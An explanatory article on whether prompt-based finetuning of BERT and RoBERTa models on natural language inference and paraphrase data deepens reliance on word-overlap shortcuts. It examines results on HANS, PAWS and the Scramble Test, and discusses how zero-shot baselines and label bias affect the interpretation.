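# Does finetuning on more labelled examples make prompt-based language models rely more on surface heuristics, and does zero-shot evaluation hide it?

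## Prompts, finetuning and the word-overlap shortcut

Finetuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on labelled examples of one task. It usually raises the model's score on that task, but part of the gain can come from a surface heuristic, which is a rule that predicts the label from a superficial feature of the text and often works on the training data. One much-studied heuristic is to predict that two sentences mean the same thing, or that the first implies the second, if they share the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat". Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, reported that a model answering from a fill-in-the-blank prompt relied less on word overlap before any training on labelled examples than it did after finetuning.

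### Two tasks on pairs of sentences

Natural language inference is the task of judging what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because it doesn't say whether the dogs are puppies or why they are running.

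Paraphrase detection is simpler because it has only two labels, same meaning or different meaning. Hugging Face, which hosts public datasets, shows examples from the question-and-answer site Quora. "What reasons would there be for Christopher Columbus be considered a villain?" and "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" count as duplicates, but "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" do not.

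Researchers adopted these tasks as tests of general language understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that inference requires a good representation of what sentences mean and no other hard machine-learning skill. The benchmarks stayed in use after newer models replaced those of that time, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) used two of them to evaluate large language models.

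### A prediction without training

BERT and RoBERTa, the models in most of the early experiments, are masked language models. Their pretraining consists largely of guessing words that the training procedure has hidden in ordinary text. A user can exploit that skill by writing the task as a text with a gap in it, a cloze prompt. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, described such a prompt as a pattern, which turns the input into a text with one blank, plus a "verbalizer", which gives each label a word from the model's vocabulary. These are the label words. For inference, a common pattern is "s1? ____, s2", where s1 is the premise and s2 the hypothesis, and the label words are "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. The dog caption becomes:

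> Two dogs are running through a field? ____, there are animals outdoors.

The model now does what pretraining taught it to do and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the blank. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, write the probability of a label y for an input x as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{M(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

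where **h** is the vector that the model computes at the blank, **w**ᵥ is the output vector for the word v, M(y) is the label word for y, and V is the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" gets 0.20, "no" 0.08 and "maybe" 0.04, and that thousands of other words share the remaining 0.68. The prediction is entailment, because "yes" is the likeliest of the three label words. Schick and Schütze divide by the total for the label words alone, which turns the same numbers into 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The ranking, and so the prediction, stays the same.

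The model has not been trained on inference at this point, so its prediction is zero-shot. Such predictions are far from reliable but better than guessing. Gao and colleagues measured 50.8% accuracy for RoBERTa-large on MNLI, the inference dataset of Williams and colleagues, compared with 32.7% for always giving the most common label.

### Finetuning with a prompt and with a classifier head

Prompt-based finetuning keeps the prompt and the label words but changes the model's weights. For each labelled pair, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label word at the blank. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 1.61 for the probability of 0.20 in the example, and zero when the correct word has a probability of 1. Training adds no parameters, so every weight it changes comes from pretraining,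 including the output vectors for "yes", "maybe" and "no".

The older method adds a classifier head, a new output layer that converts the vector at a special marker into one score per label. The model receives the two sentences joined together, with no blank to fill. The new layer's weights start as random numbers. For RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 of them in a task with two labels; a task with three labels needs 3,072. The scores are meaningless until these weights are trained, so a model with a new head has no zero-shot ability to keep or lose during finetuning. Comparing a model before and after finetuning therefore became interesting only with prompts.

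Both founding papers wanted to save on labelled data. Schick and Schütze finetuned a separate model for each of several patterns, let the models jointly label a large pool of unlabelled text, and then trained an ordinary classifier with a head on the result. With 100 labelled examples this procedure reached 74.7% on MNLI, against 47.9% for standard finetuning. Gao and colleagues dropped the unlabelled pool and worked with K labelled examples per label, usually K = 16, which comes to 48 pairs for inference. Their results for RoBERTa-large, with hand-written prompts, were these:

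| Dataset | Zero-shot prompt | Classifier head, K = 16 | Prompt-based finetuning, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy, %) | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| SNLI (accuracy, %) | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 |
| Quora Question Pairs (F1) | 49.7 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

On both inference datasets, the model with a classifier head did slightly worse after finetuning on 48 examples than the same model did with a prompt and no training. The wording of the prompt still matters a good deal after finetuning. When Gao and colleagues moved the blank to the end of the SNLI prompt, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 65.8%, and when they assigned the same three label words to the wrong labels, it fell to 60.6%. So the finetuned model still uses what it learned about the words before finetuning. The advantage of prompt-based finetuning over the classifier head shrinks with more training data. On SNLI, the classifier head matched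 their full method, which also places a few solved examples in the prompt, at around K = 256.

All of these scores come from test examples of the same kind as the training examples. They measure how often a model is right but don't show how it reaches its answers.

### The lexical overlap heuristic and its variants

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed three shortcuts that a model could learn from inference data, each a special case of the one before. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that appear in the premise as an unbroken string. The constituent heuristic also requires that string to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. All three often give the right answer, as the middle column shows.

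| Heuristic | A pair on which it is right | A pair on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

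Pairs of the first kind are called supporting examples, and those of the second kind opposing examples. An opposing example in the training data is a counterexample, because training on it can push the model away from the rule. In paraphrase detection, the heuristic is "same words, same meaning", and an opposing example is a pair such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

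### The training sets

Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, from photo captions. They showed a crowdworker each caption without its photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 caption-sentence pairs, divided equally among the three labels by design.

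Captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, so words like "yesterday" or "believe" rarely appear in them. Williams and colleagues therefore collected pairs the same way but took the premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, and the other five are used to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar styles. In both corpora, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a given premise and label, but nobody asked them for hypotheses that reuse the premise's words without following from it. McCoy and colleagues found few such pairs in MNLI and suspected the same of any inference data written by crowdworkers.

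Quora's users wrote the questions in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) for their own purposes, and the label records whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) counts 404,290 labelled pairs, 36.92% of them duplicates. Because of this imbalance, *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark that bundles QQP with other language tasks, reports F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.

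### The challenge sets

A challenge set is a test set deliberately filled with opposing examples. Utama and colleagues pair each of the three training sets with a challenge set: HANS for MNLI, the Scramble Test for SNLI, and PAWS for QQP.

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]". Each of the three heuristics has five templates for supporting examples and five for opposing ones, and each template yields 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. They tried to keep out other sources of difficulty. Any noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject for any verb, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Where an example depends on the grammar of a particular verb, that verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the example needs. The pairs for the lexical overlap heuristic exclude any that the two narrower heuristics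 would also cover.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels are hard to tell apart on HANS sentence pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, which points to neutral, but a reader would normally take it to suggest that he did not. An evaluator must therefore merge the three outputs of a model trained on MNLI into two. McCoy and colleagues take the label with the highest score and count either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Utama and colleagues first add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction. If a model gives 0.45 to entailment, 0.30 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, the first method predicts entailment and the second predicts non-entailment, by 0.55 to 0.45. McCoy and colleagues saw little difference in practice because their finetuned models nearly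 always put more than half of the probability on one label. A prompted model without training may well spread its probability more evenly. For such a model, adding would tend to raise accuracy on opposing examples (labelled non-entailment) and lower it on supporting ones (labelled entailment).

**The Scramble Test.** In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) generated comparisons of the form "X is more Y than Z". In the pairs that test word overlap, the hypothesis either repeats the premise, which makes it an entailment, or swaps X and Z, which makes it a contradiction. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". A model that ignores word order cannot distinguish the two cases and scores 50%. InferSent, a sentence encoder from before BERT, scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set but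 50.4% on these pairs, most of which it labelled as entailments. The entailment pairs are very easy because the two sentences are identical, so nearly all of the information comes from the contradiction pairs.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* because QQP rarely pairs questions that have the same words but different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They tagged the words of a real question by part of speech and type of name, then had a program fill the same sequence of tags with the same words in a different order. A language model scored the results, and the program kept only those that read almost as naturally as the original. About 3% of the source sentences passed this filter. People then corrected the grammar, and five raters judged each pair. The final Quora portion contains the 12,665 pairs on which at least four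 raters agreed. Some swaps don't change the meaning, such as reversing the states in a question about driving rules in Georgia versus Mississippi, and 31.3% of these pairs are paraphrases. A second, larger portion uses sentences from Wikipedia and adds paraphrases made by translating into German and back.

Zhang and colleagues finetuned a BERT model on QQP. It scored 90.5% on QQP's test questions but 33.5% on the Quora portion of PAWS, where answering "duplicate" every time would have scored roughly 31%.

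### What McCoy and colleagues found

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The first compared words without regard to their order, so it could do little except follow the overlap rule. The second processed words in sequence, and the third used a parse tree. The fourth was BERT, the strongest model at the time, which scored 84% on the MNLI test set. All four labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailment, so they were almost always right on supporting examples and almost always wrong on opposing ones, where their accuracy was usually under 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

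BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap. It reached 39% on opposing pairs with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". But it got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data for BERT's errors on HANS. They thought it unlikely that BERT couldn't tell subjects from objects, since earlier work had shown the same pretrained model doing well on subject-verb agreement, which requires the distinction. To test their explanation, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI's training set. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, including on opposing examples. But what it had learned did not always carry over to new sentence types. When they withheld entailed passives from the extra data (such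 as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors"), BERT got none of those right, probably because the remaining passives were all non-entailments and it had learned to label every passive that way.

These models had classifier heads and hundreds of thousands of training examples, so the results do not establish how a prompted model behaves with a few dozen examples or none.

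### The heuristic gap

Following the shortcut through such changes takes a single number. The heuristic gap is accuracy on supporting examples minus accuracy on opposing examples. For BERT on the lexical overlap part of HANS, McCoy and colleagues report 95% on the supporting pairs and 16% on the opposing ones:

$$95 - 16 = 79 \text{ percentage points}$$

The two accuracies average 55.5%, which looks close to random guessing, but random guessing would average 50% with no gap between them. Crowdworkers found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76% overall. They scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, a gap of −2 points, so their mistakes had some cause other than the word-overlap shortcut.

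The gap should be read alongside average accuracy, because a perfect model and random guessing both give a gap of zero. The gap also can't separate reliance on word overlap from a general bias towards answering "yes". Every supporting pair in HANS is an entailment and every opposing pair is not, so a model that answered "yes" to every input would show the maximum gap of 100 points. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules this out, since only about a third of that test set is entailments. But for a model that is barely above chance on ordinary pairs, a large gap could come from a general bias towards "yes". A small gap could come from a bias towards "no" or "maybe" that offsets the effect of overlapping words.

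## What happens to the shortcut as labelled examples are added

McCoy and colleagues tested BERT only after it had trained on all of MNLI, so their results don't show when the shortcut appears. Utama and colleagues measured earlier stages of training in RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that was common in research in 2021 but is very small compared with current language models. They tested it zero-shot, then finetuned it with the prompt on K = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label. For natural language inference, the largest sample has 1,536 pairs, about 0.4% of MNLI's training set.

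With so few examples, the result depends on which ones are in the sample. Utama and colleagues therefore drew five random samples of each size, finetuned a model on each, and took the median of the five scores. They kept the learning rate and the batch size (eight examples per training step) the same. They tested every model on the development set from its training dataset (the in-distribution test) and on the matching challenge set.

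| Training data | Test set | Zero-shot | K = 512 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI (accuracy, %) | 51.1 | 84.3 | +33.2 |
| MNLI | HANS (accuracy, %) | 62.6 | 54.8 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | SNLI (accuracy, %) | 49.7 | 88.1 | +38.4 |
| SNLI | Scramble Test (accuracy, %) | 64.7 | 50.1 | −14.6 |
| QQP | QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | +46.7 |
| QQP | PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | −22.2 |

In-distribution scores rose steeply with the first examples and had levelled off by K = 512, while challenge scores fell as K grew. On the Scramble Test, the finetuned model ended at 50.1%, the score a model would get by ignoring word order.

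Utama and colleagues report a zero-shot F1 of 35.4 on Quora (QQP), while Gao and colleagues measured 49.7 with the same model and prompt, although the two groups agree to within 0.3 points on MNLI and SNLI. They probably compute F1 differently. F1 can be calculated for the duplicates alone or averaged over both labels, and Utama and colleagues plot the two labels separately for PAWS. Their 29.6 on PAWS is more likely an average, since a model that called every PAWS pair a duplicate would score above 40 on duplicates alone.

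### Supporting and opposing examples apart

Accuracy rose 33.2 points on MNLI and fell 7.8 points on HANS. The HANS figure understates the loss on opposing examples, because half of HANS consists of supporting examples, and accuracy on those went up. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, where the pattern was clearest, accuracy on supporting examples reached 100% while median accuracy on opposing examples dropped below 10%, a heuristic gap of more than 90 points.

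The average moves much less than the gap because a rise in accuracy on supporting examples and a fall on opposing ones partly cancel in the average but add together in the gap. Let s be accuracy on supporting examples and o accuracy on opposing ones, so that the average is (s + o)/2 and the gap is s − o. If s rises by a points and o falls by b points, the average falls by (b − a)/2 and the gap widens by a + b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model goes from 70% on supporting examples and 60% on opposing ones to 100% and 10%. Its average drops by 10 points, from 65% to 55%, and its gap grows by 80 points, from 10 to 90.

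Relying on the overlap rule also can't push the average below 50%, because a model that always follows the rule gets every supporting example right and every opposing one wrong. The average started at 62.6%, so complete reliance on the rule would lower it by only 12.6 points, and it fell by 7.8.

The zero-shot average also limits the possible gap before finetuning. An average of 62.6% means that s and o add up to 125.2, and s cannot exceed 100, so o was at least 25.2% and the gap was at most 74.8 points. Utama and colleagues note that the zero-shot model did best on the lexical overlap part, so its average there was at least 62.6% and the same limit applies. The gap on that part therefore widened by at least 15 points, and by more if the zero-shot model made any mistakes on supporting examples.

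A median of five runs is a rough estimate for this kind of test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), 100 finetuned copies of BERT scored similarly on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object. Five other runs could easily have moved the medians by several points. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because it stayed the same when Utama and colleagues changed the prompt and the pretrained model.

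### Other prompts and other pretrained models

For MNLI they tried three more prompts, which Gao and colleagues had found by automatic search. One of them is "s1. ____, you are right, s2", with "Fine", "Plus" and "Otherwise" as label words for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Across all four prompts, zero-shot accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 51.1% on MNLI and from 61.3% to 62.6% on HANS. After finetuning at K = 512, accuracy with every prompt was about 84% on MNLI and had fallen by 5.7 to 8.8 points on HANS. The test is narrower than four prompts would suggest, because two of the automatic ones differ only in one label word and in having "you are right" or "you're right".

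The comparison of pretrained models is broader. It covers all three tasks, with each cell giving the score before and after finetuning at K = 512:

| Pretrained model | HANS (accuracy, %) | Scramble Test (accuracy, %) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 62.6 → 54.8 | 64.7 → 50.1 | 51.8 → 29.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.1 → 49.9 | 56.4 → 48.5 | 41.5 → 26.9 |
| BERT-large | 55.4 → 50.0 | 54.8 → 49.5 | 33.4 → 26.3 |
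| BERT-base | 55.9 → 50.1 | 49.9 → 42.6 | 50.8 → 29.1 |

All twelve challenge scores fell, while all twelve in-distribution scores rose by about 20 points or more. The three weaker models started lower on HANS and ended almost exactly at the 50% that the overlap rule produces. RoBERTa-large started and finished highest on every challenge set, though its final lead was small on the Scramble Test and PAWS. Even RoBERTa-large was not a large model by the standards of the time, and *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports the opposite trend as models grow.

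The overlap rule alone cannot explain BERT-base's drop from 49.9% to 42.6% on the Scramble Test. The rule gets all the entailment pairs right, so it cannot push a score below 50%, and the model must have made some other kind of mistake as well. BERT-base also started at chance, so it had shown no sensitivity to word order that it could lose.

### A classifier head in place of the prompt

Prompt-based finetuning starts from a model that can already do a little of the task, so it might be expected to protect whatever the model knows about word order. Utama and colleagues checked this by finetuning RoBERTa-large with a classifier head on the same amounts of data. At K = 512, the two methods came out close together:

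| | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

The prompted model scored higher on every test, but its lead on the challenge sets was at most 2.8 points, much less than it had lost since its zero-shot test. The two methods behaved more differently with smaller samples. On HANS, models with a classification head guessed at random when they had few examples, gave very unstable results at sizes such as K = 64, and then began labelling almost every overlapping pair as entailment. They had no early stage of better-than-chance performance on the challenge set.

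In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) finetuned models on whole datasets, using either prompts or a classifier head. They then attacked the models with programs that misspell words or swap them for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. Under attack, the prompted models were about 8 points more accurate on average. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one attack cut accuracy to 28.2% for the classifier-head model and 42.9% for the prompted model, though the two were within 1.4 points of each other on unaltered questions.

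Raman and colleagues traced part of the difference to the head's random starting weights. Adding untrained parameters to a prompted model made it much easier to fool, and removing the largest block of random weights from the head made the head model harder to fool. When they started from models without pretraining, the two methods were about equally robust. But resistance to synonyms and typing errors does not show that a model avoids the overlap rule, because a model that labels every overlapping pair as entailment could withstand many such attacks. On sentiment datasets that differed from the training data, the prompt's advantage was only 2 points.

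The prompted model in the table above is also more accurate in distribution, which could explain its small lead on the challenge sets. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) controlled for this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. They finetuned BERT-base on MNLI and SNLI samples of many sizes, interpolated between the results, and compared out-of-distribution accuracy, including on HANS, at equal in-distribution accuracy. The prompt helped on average when data were scarce. This advantage shrank with more data and was gone by about 1,000 training examples for natural language inference, or roughly K = 330, which fits the small margins at K = 512.

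They also found that zero-shot prediction was no more robust, on average, than the trend for prompted models would predict at such low accuracy. This is only weak evidence against a special zero-shot resistance to shortcuts, because the average combines HANS with ordinary inference datasets, including one of clinical text, on which finetuning with MNLI or SNLI should help. Those gains could mask a loss confined to sentence pairs with overlapping words.

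### More examples or more training steps

Models finetuned on more data usually also train for more steps. With eight examples per step, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 12 steps for the 96 inference pairs at K = 32 and 192 steps for the 1,536 pairs at K = 512. If the number of epochs stays the same, the model trained on the larger sample gets sixteen times as many weight updates, and the extra updates alone might produce the shortcut.

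To separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps, Utama and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the number of epochs. At K = 32 they trained for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs (120 to 600 steps), and at K = 512 for 1 to 9 epochs (192 to 1,728 steps). In both series, accuracy on the opposing examples of HANS dropped early and then stayed about level. One epoch at K = 512 takes as many steps as 16 epochs at K = 32, and at that point the model trained on less data had the higher overall score on HANS. Utama and colleagues concluded that the amount of data matters more than the number of steps.

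Comparing models at equal steps is right, but the same number of steps can produce different amounts of learning. After several passes over the same 96 pairs, a model may already give the correct label words a probability close to 1. The loss is then near zero, and further steps hardly change the weights. At K = 512, each of the first 192 steps uses eight new pairs. So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that new examples strengthen the shortcut more than repeated ones do, but it doesn't show that a small sample is safe.

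Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found the shortcut at full strength with the smallest sample. They finetuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI with K = 16, using the same prompt and label words. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, their models scored 99.0% on supporting examples and 9.3% on opposing ones, averaged over three runs. Utama and colleagues report about the same split, but only at the end of a gradual decline, with 32 times as much data.

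Training time is one possible reason for the difference. Kavumba and colleagues built on the code and settings of Gao and colleagues, who trained for 1,000 steps, tested the model every 100 steps on a small development set, and kept the best version. With 48 pairs and eight per step, 1,000 steps would be about 167 epochs. If training time is the reason, the number of steps matters more than Utama and colleagues allow, but their own models at K = 32 had stopped changing well before 600 steps. The particular 48 pairs could also matter, as could keeping the best version, which favours in-distribution accuracy. Nobody varied these factors one at a time. Together, the two papers show that more data tends to strengthen the shortcut under fixed settings, and that 48 pairs are enough to produce it under other settings.

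### How far the 16-example results go

Kavumba and colleagues tested only finetuned models, so their results show how large the gap is after a little training but not how much of it the training caused. For HANS, the zero-shot average from Utama and colleagues provides the missing baseline, since the pretrained model and the prompt are the same. Over all three heuristics, the MNLI models of Kavumba and colleagues scored 98.7% on supporting examples and 7.4% on opposing ones, a gap of 91.3 points. The zero-shot gap was at most 74.8 points, so finetuning on 48 pairs must have widened it.

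The same reasoning does not settle the question for their SNLI models. These scored 91.3% and 31.7% on HANS, and the gap of 59.6 points is below the upper limit for the zero-shot model. Their average of 61.5% is also about a point below the zero-shot 62.6%. On the lexical overlap part, they got 57.0% of the opposing examples right, against 9.3% for the models finetuned on MNLI, although results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 17.8 points). Both sets of models were finetuned on the same number of examples, so K alone does not determine how strong the shortcut becomes.

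Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words in each HANS sentence and kept the original labels. The models finetuned on MNLI still labelled most pairs as entailment, and their accuracy on lexical overlap examples that oppose the heuristic fell only from 9.3% to 6.8%. Kavumba and colleagues concluded from this that prompted models barely rely on meaning. But the models finetuned on SNLI had been using word order to reject false entailments, since shuffling reduced their accuracy on the same kind of example from 57.0% to 16.7%.

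### Cues in a single sentence

Some shortcuts, unlike word overlap, depend on only one of the two texts. If crowdworkers often write "not" when they have to contradict a caption, a model can predict contradiction from the hypothesis alone. To find such cues, Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with a classifier head on only the hypotheses. They counted a test pair as containing a cue if most of these models labelled it correctly, and compared the prompted models on pairs with and without cues.

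At K = 16, the prompted models scored 82.2% on the SNLI pairs with a cue and 67.1% on the rest. The difference on MNLI was twice as large, 69.5% against 38.6%, but the MNLI split is doubtful. It rests on a hypothesis-only accuracy of 90.1%, when guessing would give about 33%. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports only 62.0% for RoBERTa on MNLI from hypotheses alone, and cites 90.2% for RoBERTa with both sentences. The models that defined the MNLI split may therefore have seen the premises too. If so, the split separates easy pairs from hard ones, and a large difference between them is weak evidence of reliance on shortcuts. The corresponding hypothesis-only accuracies for SNLI, 71.9% and 71.8%, agree well, so the 15-point difference there is better evidence.

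Kavumba and colleagues varied the amount of data only on COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of everyday reasoning. Each question describes a situation and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. For example, a host cancels a party either because she worried that she would catch the flu or because she was certain that she had it, and the second answer is correct. To identify questions with cues within the answers, they used an existing split based on models that had seen only the answers. To identify questions with cues that connect the question with an answer, they shuffled the words of both answers. RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time, and they treated the questions that most of their models solved in this form as containing a cue.

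| Training examples (total) | Question-answer cue: with / without (%) | Gap | Answer-only cue: with / without (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 / 55.7 | 27.3 | 79.1 / 77.4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 81.6 / 57.9 | 23.7 | 77.0 / 77.4 | −0.4 |
| 32 | 82.4 / 53.5 | 28.9 | 77.7 / 76.8 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 84.4 / 53.8 | 30.6 | 80.2 / 78.1 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 87.0 / 57.9 | 29.1 | 83.7 / 80.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 87.9 / 54.2 | 33.7 | 84.6 / 80.0 | 4.6 |

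Cues within the answers made no clear difference to accuracy up to 32 labelled examples, and a small difference after that. The overlap shortcut also grew as examples were added, but on HANS accuracy fell on the examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Here, accuracy on the questions without a cue rose from 77.4% to 80.0%. The final gap of 4.6 points between questions with and without a cue is also an average of only three runs, which varied by one to two points.

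The gap for question-answer cues was large from the start. Accuracy on questions without a cue stayed between 53% and 58%, little better than chance, so nearly all of the improvement from further examples came on questions with a cue. It is less clear that these cues are superficial. Many COPA questions can be answered from the meanings of the words, whatever their order. For example, if someone tips a bottle, liquid will probably pour out. A model that answers such a question with the words shuffled may be using ordinary knowledge of the world, and the questions without a cue may simply be harder. Zero-shot scores on both groups would have shown how much of the 27-point gap at eight examples existed before finetuning.

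## What a zero-shot score shows and what it leaves out

Zero-shot testing does not hide the loss of robustness that follows finetuning. Utama and colleagues also ran the challenge sets on the pretrained model, which is how they discovered that it relied less on word overlap than the finetuned model did. But a zero-shot score only measures the model before finetuning, so the finetuned model needs its own test.

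The zero-shot score is also a poor predictor of how a model will do on that later test. Kavumba and colleagues finetuned the same RoBERTa-large on MNLI and on SNLI, so with the same prompt both models start from the same zero-shot score on HANS, but after finetuning they scored far apart on the opposing pairs. Zero-shot scores are only slightly better predictors when the pretrained models differ. The four that Utama and colleagues tested on PAWS kept their order after finetuning, but the spread between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

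### What a constant answer scores

How strongly a zero-shot score supports a claim of robustness depends on what a model could score without reading the sentences. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on HANS, which has equal numbers of two labels, and about 33% on MNLI, which has three. Because of this 17-point difference, zero-shot accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable, although Utama and colleagues point out that accuracy was higher on HANS (62.6%) than on MNLI (51.1%).

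| Test set | Always "yes" | Always "no" | RoBERTa-large, zero-shot | RoBERTa-large, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy, %) | about 33 | about 33 | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS (accuracy, %) | 50 | 50 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| SNLI (accuracy, %) | about 33 | about 33 | 49.7 | 88.1 |
| Scramble Test (accuracy, %) | 50 | 50 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| QQP (F1) | 27.0 | 38.7 | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS (F1) | 23.8 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

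The constant-answer figures for QQP and PAWS are averages of the F1 scores for the two labels, calculated from the share of duplicates in each whole dataset (36.92% for QQP and 31.3% for PAWS).

One way to compare the sets is to divide the model's lead over a constant answer by the largest lead possible. For HANS and MNLI, the zero-shot results are:

$$\frac{62.6 - 50}{100 - 50} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \frac{51.1 - 33.3}{100 - 33.3} = 0.27$$

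On this scale, the pretrained model scored 0.29 on the Scramble Test and 0.25 on SNLI, so it did about equally well on challenge pairs and ordinary pairs, and not very well on either. At K = 512, it scored 0.76 on MNLI and 0.10 on HANS. This supports a modest version of the claim, that the model had no special weakness on overlapping pairs before finetuning and a large one afterwards. Even this version needs some caution, because HANS sentences are short and simple. HANS also has only 30 templates, each worth 3.3 points, so a lead of 12.6 points amounts to fewer than four templates.

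Utama and colleagues report the final PAWS score of 29.6 as F1, probably averaged over both labels. A model that always answers "duplicate" would get an F1 of 47.7 for duplicates and 0 for non-duplicates, which average 23.8. Its accuracy would be 31.3%, so the score of 29.6 is easy to misread as an accuracy. Because 29.6 is close to both figures, either reading suggests that the finetuned model calls nearly every PAWS pair a duplicate.

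The zero-shot score of 51.8 depends more on the metric. Randomly labelling 31.3% of the pairs "duplicate" gives an average F1 of 50.0. The usual PAWS test set for Quora questions has only 677 pairs, so a difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance. On QQP, the zero-shot model scored 35.4, lower than the 38.7 from always answering "not duplicate". RoBERTa-large therefore showed almost no ability to detect paraphrases with this prompt, and it had little sensitivity to word order to lose. Finetuning taught it the task and the shortcut together. The evidence for robustness before finetuning comes from the two inference datasets.

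### Telling a label bias from an ability

A model that tends to answer "no" will do well on opposing examples for a reason that has nothing to do with word order. Let s be accuracy on the supporting half of HANS, o accuracy on the opposing half, and r the percentage of all HANS pairs that the model labels as entailment. The model answers "entailment" on s% of the supporting pairs and on (100 − o)% of the opposing ones, so

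$$r = \frac{s + (100 - o)}{2} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad s - o = 2r - 100.$$

On HANS, then, the heuristic gap only records how often the model answers "entailment". The average of s and o shows whether it gives that answer more often when it is correct. Three invented models illustrate the difference. All of them average 62.6%, like zero-shot RoBERTa-large:

| Tendency | Supporting (%) | Opposing (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) | Labelled entailment (%) |
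|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "yes" | 100 | 25.2 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| None | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Towards "no" | 25.2 | 100 | 62.6 | −74.8 | 12.6 |

If a researcher reported results only for the opposing examples, the third model would appear unaffected by the shortcut, although it rejects three quarters of the valid inferences.

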